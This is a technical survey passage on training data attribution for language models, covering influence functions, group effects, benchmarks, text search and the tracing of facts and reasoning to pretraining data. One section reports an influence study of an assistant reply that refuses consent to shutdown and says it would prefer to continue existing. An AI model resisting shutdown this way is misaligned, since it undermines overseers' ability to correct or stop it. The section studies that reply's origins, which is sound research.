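Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of a single example stands out from the noise. They trained small image networks on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, then retrained without each image in turn. They repeated this with ten sets of starting parameters or ten batch orders, and saved five checkpoints per run. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this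 large if the true effect were zero. These are the averages for a two-layer network:

| Training images | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | Starting parameters | 0.331 |
| 150 digits | Batch order | 0.025 |
| 500 photographs | Starting parameters | 0.692 |
| 500 photographs | Batch order | 0.487 |

Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, and only one average meets that standard. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so the average of 0.692 suggests that this test overstates the noise. Larger networks were less predictable. On the digits, with only the batch order varying, the average p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the network had a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

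Scores can be stable without being accurate. In an experiment on the digits that varied the starting parameters, the cosine similarity of gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for actual retraining, which means its scores were much more stable. But no method's average scores, including those of cosine similarity, correlated with the average effects of retraining. The scores correlated better with the effect of one extra training step on the example.

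A few pairs of images had clear effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. This advice is hard to follow because finding those pairs requires the repeated retraining that attribution is meant to avoid.

### Predicting a distribution

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each trained model as a random draw and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of outputs over many training runs.

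Suppose that every training run with a certain example gives a loss of 1.0, while half of the runs without it give 0.5 and the other half 1.5. Removing the example has no effect on the average loss, but it makes the loss vary between runs. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.5. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest effect on the average output was not the one with the largest effect as measured by this distance. For a digit classifier, they used influence functions to predict which images could be removed to make an output vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the predictions. They also report that considering the whole distribution improves the choice of which data to discard when training vision transformers.

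Some researchers argue that leave-one-out tests are noisy but not fundamentally flawed. Even if a method predicts the distribution of retraining results well, its predictions will correlate poorly with the measured results when the tester retrains too few models. This may explain part of the negative result of Nguyen and colleagues, who used only ten runs for each removed image.

The same work gives a new account of what influence functions compute. Differentiating through a training run gives the rate at which the final parameters change as an example loses weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, if training goes on long enough, with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, and ends at a local minimum, this rate approaches

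$$H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta) + \text{a part along flat directions}$$

Here $H^{+}$ inverts the Hessian only in directions where the loss is curved. The first term is the influence function, calculated at whichever minimum the run reached, so the loss need not be bowl-shaped or have only one minimum. To approximate the distribution of models trained without $z$, one can train several models on all the data and shift each by its own influence estimate, $\frac{1}{n}H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta)$.

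The proof also assumes that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions and the remaining curvatures are not arbitrarily close to zero. In a test on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the part along flat directions hardly mattered.

This result justifies influence functions as derivatives, but not as predictions of what happens when a training example is removed completely. In the earlier example with parameters $a$ and $b$, the derivative was correctly zero, but retraining from the original starting point still led to different parameters. Training of large models also usually stops well before it reaches a minimum.

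### Why scores do not add up

The effect of removing a group of examples is easier to measure than the effect of removing one, because it is usually larger relative to the noise. But predicting it from individual scores requires the separate effects to sum to the group's effect. The sum is too small for redundant examples, such as the two encyclopedia pages about Warsaw, and too large for complementary ones. Suppose a model needs two pages to say where Anna's mother was born, one that names her mother and another that gives the mother's birthplace. If removing either page raises the loss by 1.0, and removing both also raises it by 1.0, the separate effects sum to twice the true effect.

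These problems occur even in linear regression. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, use the term amplification for a group effect that exceeds the sum of its members' effects. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10 is 5.2. Removing one 10 lowers it by 1.2, but removing both lowers it by 3.2. Each number has a leverage of 0.2, so the formula gives a joint effect of $2 \times 0.8/0.6$, or about 2.7, times the single effect. With a leverage of 0.45, the ratio would be 11.

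The opposite problem, cancellation, occurs when removing more examples has a smaller effect. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training data, which is 0, 5 and 10, and the query is its loss on another 5. The prediction is exactly right. Removing either the 0 or the 10 makes it wrong by 2.5, but removing both makes it right again.

Additive scores can still be useful for ranking groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* reports that, for many kinds of groups in real datasets, the predicted effects correlated well with the actual ones even when the errors were large. For instance, underestimating every group's effect by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. But the paper's theory shows that the correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

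Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the estimate for large groups. If a group $U$ makes up a fraction $p$ of the $n$ training examples, and $H_U$ is its average Hessian, the estimated change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta \approx d - \frac{p}{1-p}\left(I - H^{-1}H_U\right)d, \qquad d = \frac{1}{(1-p)\,n}\,H^{-1}\sum_{z \in U}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

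The vector $d$ is the sum of the ordinary influence estimates divided by $1-p$, because the remaining examples make up a larger share of the smaller dataset. The other term corrects for any difference between the group's curvature and the average. It includes products of one member's Hessian and another's gradient, so it can reflect interactions between pairs. When we remove both 10s from the five numbers, the ordinary estimates sum to −1.92. Dividing by 0.6 gives −3.2, which is exact because every number has the same curvature.

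For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction almost always raised the correlation with retraining by more than 40% for random groups containing over 36% of the data. For groups of images from one class, the gain was at least 15%. But for a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the ordinary nor the corrected estimates correlated significantly with retraining.

Group effects also complicate the search for the set of examples whose removal would change a prediction most. The usual shortcut is to take the examples with the highest individual scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail in linear regression even when the individual scores are perfect. They recommend removing the top example, refitting the model, recalculating the scores and repeating. In tests on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, this method had larger effects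 on average than the shortcut.

The adaptive method can still miss clusters of similar examples. In the earlier case of photograph A, its copy and photograph B, removing B has an effect of 6, while removing only A or only its copy has no effect. The method would start with B, although the most influential pair is A and its copy, which have an effect of 10 when removed together.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) uses an exact search to find the most influential set, but only in problems that come down to a single coefficient or similar quantity. Across several datasets, it found that step-by-step selection usually came close to the largest possible effect but often chose different examples. A set can therefore be nearly as influential as possible without being the only good explanation of a result.

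### What the common tests reward

Researchers use several tests of attribution, and each favors different strengths:

| Test | What earns a high score | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out retraining | Accurate effects for single examples | Good methods, if training noise hides the effects |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Correctly ranking models trained on random subsets | Interactions within groups, and the size of effects |
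| Removing top-ranked examples and retraining | Finding a small set with a large combined effect | Errors in the rest of the ranking |
| Finding planted examples, such as wrong labels | Recognizing the planted kind of example | Whether those examples caused a given output |
| Task benchmarks | Usefulness for a job such as filtering data | Whether the scores reflect causes at all |

Hu and colleagues question whether a higher LDS shows that a method is better or only that it fits the assumption that the effects of training examples add up. Random subsets also rarely separate a few near-duplicates from the rest of the data, so the LDS barely tests a method on the removals that matter most to someone looking for the cause of an output.

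The ranking of methods depends on the test. On neural networks in the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues found that cosine similarity was better than chance on the LDS but not at finding wrong labels, while the reverse was true of representer points. TRAK did best on both.

*DATE-LM* (2025) compares methods on three practical tasks for language models: selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and simple methods that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on how each test was set up. When the task is tracing facts, for example, text search can easily find a passage that repeats the query's words, whether or not the model learned the fact from that passage.

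### Do the methods agree?

If several methods estimated the same quantity well, they would rank training examples similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Some methods use gradients, and others use the model's internal representations, embeddings from separate models, or shared words.

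Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied by task, but was similar across models. A user therefore cannot assume that a text search that needs little compute will produce the same ranking as a gradient method, even if the two score equally well on a benchmark.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such benchmark results reflect agreement about which of two documents matters more, rather than about the whole ranking. To test pairwise agreement, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents per query and used the difference between one method's scores for the two documents to predict which of them a second method ranked higher. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a predictor with only one input can do little except follow the first method's order or reverse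 it. Its accuracy is therefore roughly $(1+|\tau|)/2$, where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation between the full rankings, so a modest correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 70% accuracy.

Two attribution methods can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. Checking accuracy requires some independent knowledge of which training data mattered.

### Removing known evidence

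Sindlinger and colleagues obtained such knowledge by controlling what their models could learn from. They chose a grammatical pattern or fact, removed the sentences that contained it, and trained one GPT-2-type model on all the data and another on the rest. They then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these queries, there is good reason to think the removed sentences made the difference.

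The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Each grammar test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. At 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns from 75% to 50%, on words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative from 86% to 54%, and on the word order of certain questions from 59% to 45%. Larger models learned to use quantifiers after "there are" even from the filtered text, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. With 68 million tokens, filtering lowered accuracy on this pattern from 92% to 69%.

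Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts and, for each training collection, considered only those whose two entities appeared together at least ten times. The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens answered 18.8% of these correctly, and a model trained on Wikipedia answered 20.5%. Filtering lowered the scores by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively. It also corrected some answers, for instance by removing sentences about Warsaw, which had competed with Prague as the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

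For the attribution test, they compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks passages by shared words and gives rare words more weight. Each method searched a sample of about 5 million sentences. A sentence's score was its influence on the correct version of the query minus its influence on the incorrect version, which should cancel out whatever the two versions have in common. Precision is the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the target pattern or fact:

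| Target | Correct and incorrect versions | Best precision of the three methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Question word order | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
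| Facts, openly licensed text | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same kind of pair | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest. BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns is less impressive than it looks, because the two versions differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one score from the other leaves little but a search for "himself". On facts, the subtraction hurt BM25 because it left only the name of the answer, such as "France". BM25 did much better there when it used the correct version alone.

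Most people who use attribution don't have an incorrect version to subtract. Using only the correct version made little difference to the three influence methods for quantifiers, question word order and facts, but it was not enough to reliably find the relevant sentences for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative.

Even when precision is low, the other sentences may still be relevant. Many of K-FAC's top results for grammar contained part of the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" fits "the boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides causal support from retraining experiments that took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Across 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

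For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the single mentions may have taught the model which names are likely answers. Others probably ranked highly because the scoring method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short passage. Of the top results, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

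Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed. The full and filtered models started from the same parameters but saw their data in independent orders, so chance may explain why they differed on some of the queries.

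## Which documents teach a language model a fact?

The simplest way to look for the source of a fact is to search the training data for the words that state it. This search can find statements of the fact, but it can't measure how they affected the model.

### Ranking passages by shared words

BM25 adds up a score for every query word that appears in a passage:

$$\text{BM25}(q,z)=\sum_{t \in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t+k\left(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar\ell\right)}$$

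Here $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, and $f_t$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in passage $z$. The passage has $\ell$ words and the average passage has $\bar\ell$. The settings $k$ and $b$ are often 1.2 and 0.75. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction grows as a word repeats but never exceeds $k+1$, and it is smaller for longer passages.

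Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages with an average of 100 words. "Capital" appears in 100 of them, "Poland" in 10 and "Warsaw" in 5, so the three words have weights of 2.30, 4.56 and 5.20. A search for all three gives these scores:

| Passage | Words | "Capital" | "Poland" | "Warsaw" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry stating the fact | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.06 |
| News report on the Polish parliament | 100 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11.47 |
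| Article on venture capital | 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.18 |

The entry correctly ranks just above the news report, but a third mention of "Poland" would raise the report's score to 12.37 and reverse the order. A passage saying that the Polish government sits in Warszawa would score zero because it shares none of the three words.

### Searching for exact phrases

Finding an exact phrase in trillions of words requires an index. The search engine infini-gram, released in 2024, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the passage that starts there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted positions are 2 ("cat sat…"), 6 ("mat"), 4 ("on the…"), 3 ("sat on…"), 1 ("the cat…") and 5 ("the mat").

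All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To find where they begin, the program compares the phrase with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain that point, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons. A similar search finds where the occurrences end, and the distance between the two points is the number of matches. The main requirement is storage, since at 5 bytes per position the array takes up 5 terabytes for every trillion tokens.

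*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that uses this kind of search while a user reads a model's response. It marks segments that occur word for word in the training data and displays the matching documents. The tool searches trillions of tokens from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It covers three OLMo models, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes their training data.

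A match between a model's output and its training data proves that the model had the opportunity to learn those words. If the match is long and unusual, the model probably did not produce the words independently. But a match does not identify which document caused the output. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and removing one of two identical pages may change nothing. The search would also return the same documents for any other model that had the same training data and wrote the same sentence. Finding no match proves little, because a model can learn a fact from a paraphrase or a translation.

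### A test with known answers

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find the training sentences that state a fact in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They took sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated with the facts in each, and hid one entity at a time to make about 1.56 million training examples. They then fine-tuned Google's mT5 language model to fill in the hidden entities. The main test used only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward, so it had probably learned them from these sentences.

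Gradients for every example would have taken too much computation, so each method ranked a smaller set for each query. The set contained all the sentences that stated the fact, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples. This made the task easier than a full search for the gradient and embedding methods, because the set contained fewer wrong sentences that they could rank above the correct ones. It didn't make the task easier for BM25, because the set included the wrong sentences that BM25 ranked highest.

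The measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the first sentence in the ranking states the fact, 0.5 if the second is the first to do so, 0.1 if the tenth is, and so on. Akyürek and colleagues also ran the test on invented facts about 5,000 made-up entities. These are the scores for the best version of each method:

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
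| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| TracIn and internal representations combined | 0.68 | 1.00 |

BM25 scored highest on real facts without any tuning, although Akyürek and colleagues had tried many settings for the other methods. TracIn scored 0.62 with checkpoints saved during pretraining, but only 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model learned these facts. Both neural methods also worked best when they used only the model's first layer, which represents individual words, so they, like BM25, may have relied partly on shared words.

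Two differences could explain why the invented facts reversed the result. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query and the sentence that answered it could have few words in common. The model also couldn't have learned anything about these facts beforehand. When a model has already partly learned a fact, its gradients are small and TracIn has little to measure, a problem called saturation. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

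A gradient method could also lose points in this test for correctly identifying an influential sentence that doesn't state the fact.

### Stating a fact and making it more likely

Chang and colleagues measured separately whether a passage states a fact and how much it influences the model's answer. They gave their 8-billion-parameter model 5,415 factual queries and searched all 365 million passages of its pretraining data with three methods: BM25, the text-embedding model Gecko, and their gradient method, TrackStar. Another language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. For each of the top ten passages, they measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

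| Method | MRR | Queries with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Training on the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as training on the passages BM25 retrieved. BM25's retrieval errors do not explain this gap. In a smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, a training step on a sentence annotated as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a sentence TrackStar retrieved.

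The influence test favors TrackStar, which ranks passages using gradients from the same finished model. The test also measures what a passage would add now, which may differ from what it contributed during pretraining. If a passage taught the model a fact early on, one more training step on it may have little effect. Measuring the passages' original contribution would require removing them and pretraining again.

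The results also cast doubt on smaller tests, because a method that can pick the right sentence from a short list may be useless for searching a real training set. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues, with only 300 wrong sentences per query, its MRR was 0.401. When they ran it against all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001.

### Why influential passages often omit the fact

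A model that doesn't know a fact can still make a good guess. Any text that improves the guess will raise the probability of the right answer, and Chang and colleagues found several kinds:

- **Common answers.** A passage that mentions New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to any question about a city. Of TrackStar's top results, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name.
- **Related names.** For the query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. It could help the model associate the first name with the country, and so with the correct answer, Addis Ababa.
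- **Repeated patterns.** For the query about whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It shows that the answer to such a question often resembles the name of the place.
- **Indirect evidence.** A passage saying that the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema was born in Amsterdam supports the guess that his native language was Dutch.

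Some results were noise. The top-ranked passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics. Long or repetitive passages sometimes ranked highly because many weak similarities added up.

The mix of top results depended on how common the fact was. When its two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top results stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Partial matches were more frequent for rarer facts. Results that stated the fact also became less frequent when the entities appeared together in more than 10,000 passages, perhaps because the model had learned these facts early and their gradients had become small.

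Wrong answers followed a similar pattern. For 28.5% of the queries the model answered incorrectly, at least one top-ranked passage stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other influential passages for wrong answers contained only partial matches, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and common associations.

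As models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, their accuracy on these facts rose from 16.3% to 32.4%, and TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often. The same happened as each model trained on more text, likely because a better model has learned more individual facts and relies less on guesses. Even for the largest model, though, many influential passages did not state the fact.

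### Counting and removing the evidence

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used document counts rather than attribution scores to study where models learn facts. They counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the entities in a question and the entity in its answer. The more such documents there were, the more likely a model was to answer correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about those facts well. A survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reports that models have kept failing on rare facts even as they have grown.

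A correlation could arise because common facts are also easier to guess, so removal experiments are a more direct test. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of early pretraining for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They chose facts that a model had just learned, went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced selected documents, and trained again on otherwise identical data. They ran each version five times because even exact repeats gave slightly different results.

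Replacing every document that mentioned both entities affected 0.5–4.7% of the text. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity removed the learning completely, and accuracy on other facts barely changed. Because this second change affected 17–44% of documents, it doesn't show which individual mentions mattered. The model may also have learned something about the facts from earlier text, which the experiment did not change.

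Earlier text is probably not the full explanation, because Sindlinger and colleagues applied their filter to the whole training set and still found only a small effect on facts.

For questions without two clear entities, Nadkarni and colleagues used text search to choose which documents to replace. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each science or general-knowledge question, using either BM25 or a neural search model. On one set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48% with BM25 and to 59% with neural search. Always picking the most common option would score 25%. BM25 had the larger effect on all three question sets and for both model sizes. The documents BM25 finds can therefore have a large causal effect as a group, even though BM25 ignores the model. Nadkarni and colleagues did not test a gradient method, which might have had a larger effect.

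In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) kept the documents but used a program to replace the names of people, places and organizations with labels such as PERSON184 before pretraining. The labels were new in every document, and the program missed 10–13% of names. A 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 34.7% of factual questions from memory when trained on ordinary text, but only 3.9% when trained on the anonymized text. When the answer was in a passage supplied with the question, the model trained on anonymized text did slightly better, 48.5% against 43.2%, so it could still find answers in text it was given.

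The drop shows that names matter a great deal, but it overstates how much the model failed to learn, because Cohen and colleagues also anonymized the test questions. A model asked where PERSON1 was born could not answer even if it had learned the birthplace of every person in the training data.

### Choosing a method

The right tool depends on why someone wants the documents. Text search is better for checking whether the training data supports a statement or contains a copied passage. Exact search suits quotations and distinctive phrases, and BM25 suits facts that authors may word differently. Both also work when the model's parameters are unavailable, as long as the training data is searchable.

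Gradient methods are more useful than text search for explaining an answer that no document states, such as a wrong guess based on a person's name. Unlike text search, they can also show why two models trained on the same text answer differently. Their results need closer inspection, because a passage may rank highly for a reason that has little to do with the fact.

Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between text search and gradient methods. Someone investigating an important error should therefore run both over as much of the data as possible and combine the results, rather than run a gradient method only on documents shortlisted by text search. If the developer has published checkpoints and the order of the training data, as Ai2 has for OLMo, the investigator can then replace the selected documents, repeat part of the training and see whether the error goes away.

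## What does attribution show about how language models generalize?

When a model gives a good answer, it may be repeating a passage from its training data or applying something more general that it learned from many passages. You can't tell which from the answer alone, but influence scores offer some evidence. If the model is splicing together passages it has seen, the most influential ones should closely match its answer, whereas if it has learned a broader idea or method, they may share only that idea or method with the answer.

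### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence roughly follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in a passage's rank divides its influence score by about the same number, so a small share of the data has most of the influence, but no handful of passages dominates. *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic's summary of this work, adds that one passage's influence is much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. This suggests that the models were not reciting individual passages. It doesn't rule out memorization of text that occurs thousands of times, since each copy might have only a small influence.

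The most influential passages also changed with model size. For a math problem about clips, the top passage for the 810-million-parameter model shared little with the problem except the word "clip", while the top passage for the largest model explained the reasoning for a similar problem.

Influence across languages also grew with model size. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages with the most influence on an English query, translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and measured the same passages' influence on the translations. It was considerably stronger in larger models, so these models must process the same idea in partly the same way across languages. But the test used only passages chosen for the English query, so it doesn't show whether English or Korean text influences Korean answers more.

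On average, influence was spread about evenly across the network's layers. The most influential passages in the lowest and highest layers tended to share wording with the query, while those in the middle layers shared its theme. All these results exclude the attention layers.

### Where does a refusal to be shut down come from?

In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant replies that it does not consent and would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

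For the smallest model, the top passages included a history of Anglican churches in the American colonies and a news report about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing". These passages shared words with the reply but were unrelated to its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, learns that its human companions must leave and asks them why. Another top passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. When Grosse and colleagues searched passages shortlisted by shared words, the top result was an account of chronic illness, written as an argument between parts of the body.

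Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-playing probably comes from imitating similar behavior in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. The Hal scene makes this plausible, but the desert story has no AI in it. We can't tell from the scores whether the model was imitating particular stories or had learned a general link between facing death and wanting to live, because either might produce much the same list.

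They also can't show what fine-tuning contributed, because the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant and Grosse and colleagues calculated influence on the pretrained model. They searched only part of the pretraining data, and they expect influence functions to miss some important changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. The ability to plan might depend on such changes.

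### When key phrases change order

Although the largest models appeared to grasp themes, a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero.

In the Warsaw example, this would mean that the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" helps a model complete "The capital of Poland is", while "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" hardly helps at all. This is probably because language models learn to predict the next token, so the second sentence trains the model to predict "Poland" after "Warsaw", not "Warsaw" after "Poland". If the model stored the fact independently of word order, both sentences should help.

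This comparison is more controlled than reading a list of top passages because only the order of the words changes. But like the other findings about these models, it relies on influence scores, which Grosse and colleagues did not check by removing passages and pretraining again.

### Facts and mathematical procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the training documents that influenced models' factual answers with those that influenced their mathematical answers. They gave 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions to each of two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. One factual question asked for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. For the mathematical questions, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller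 model also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers chose types of mathematical problem that each model got right at least 80% of the time.

For each question, they then used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, and they calculated the correlation between the scores for every pair of questions. Scores for mathematical questions of the same type were positively correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, so each fact seemed to depend on its own set of documents.

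For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones, although Ruis and colleagues counted a mathematical answer as present even when its steps were in separate documents. For the larger model, whose factual questions were more obscure, the figures were 30% and zero.

Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points, and another was an exam question about the slope formula.

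Ruis and colleagues infer that the models learn procedures from documents that describe or apply them, then use those procedures on new numbers. They call this procedural knowledge and contrast it with retrieving a stored answer.

### How strong is the case for procedural knowledge?

The correlations show that the same documents help or hurt many questions of one type, but similar wording could also cause this. To test this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The control questions were mostly uncorrelated, which is good evidence against the wording explanation, although they found that the format of the written steps explained some of the correlation. The size of a correlation matters much more here than its statistical significance, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.0025 would reach the p-values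 they report, which are below 0.00000004.

The absence of answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence, because an answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample. Ruis and colleagues therefore also searched a random part of the 5 million documents. They found steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and equations, they found only three steps in total, so the missing answers provide little evidence about those two tasks.

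Even for arithmetic, the models might be retrieving answers from their training data. A statement such as "7 − 4 = 3" may be so common that no single copy has much influence. Statements of very common facts also appeared less often among Chang and colleagues' top results.

Ruis and colleagues consider whether the models might rely on documents too rare to appear in their sample. They think this is unlikely because the tasks are so simple and the top-ranked documents so relevant. The slope documents support this view, since 100 random web documents would rarely include one that explains how to calculate a slope.

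Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. This fits the idea that models learn a procedure from many documents. But in the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematics than for facts. This may be noise, because the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

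Code had an unusually large influence on the mathematical answers. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common among the top documents as in the pretraining data, and other sources of code were twice as common. The same sources were overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores, so the scores don't show that adding more code would improve the answers.

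Ruis and colleagues tested their method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading-comprehension tasks, then repeated the fine-tuning without the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most influential. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or those chosen by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC to find examples that affect accuracy, but showing that the slope documents taught the models to calculate slopes would require pretraining without those documents.

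*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports related experiments in which training models first on abstract, algorithm-like data improved their later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. But "procedural" has a different meaning there, so the experiments don't test whether models learn from worked solutions in ordinary documents.

### Which kinds of text support social reasoning?

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averages influence scores over types of text, because individual scores are noisy. The researchers studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, whose training data is public. A classifier sorted the documents into 576 types, one for each combination of 24 topics, such as literature or health, and 24 formats, such as news article or customer support. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents of each type, about 5.7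 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar.

The queries came from four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge requires reasoning about science. Two sections of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cover social science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). If subject matter determined which text was useful, the two social tests should have had similar profiles across the 576 types. Instead, SocialIQA differed from all three other tests, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.22. The correlations among the other three were between 0.53 and 0.86. (The paper also gives this range as 0.76 to 0.86.)

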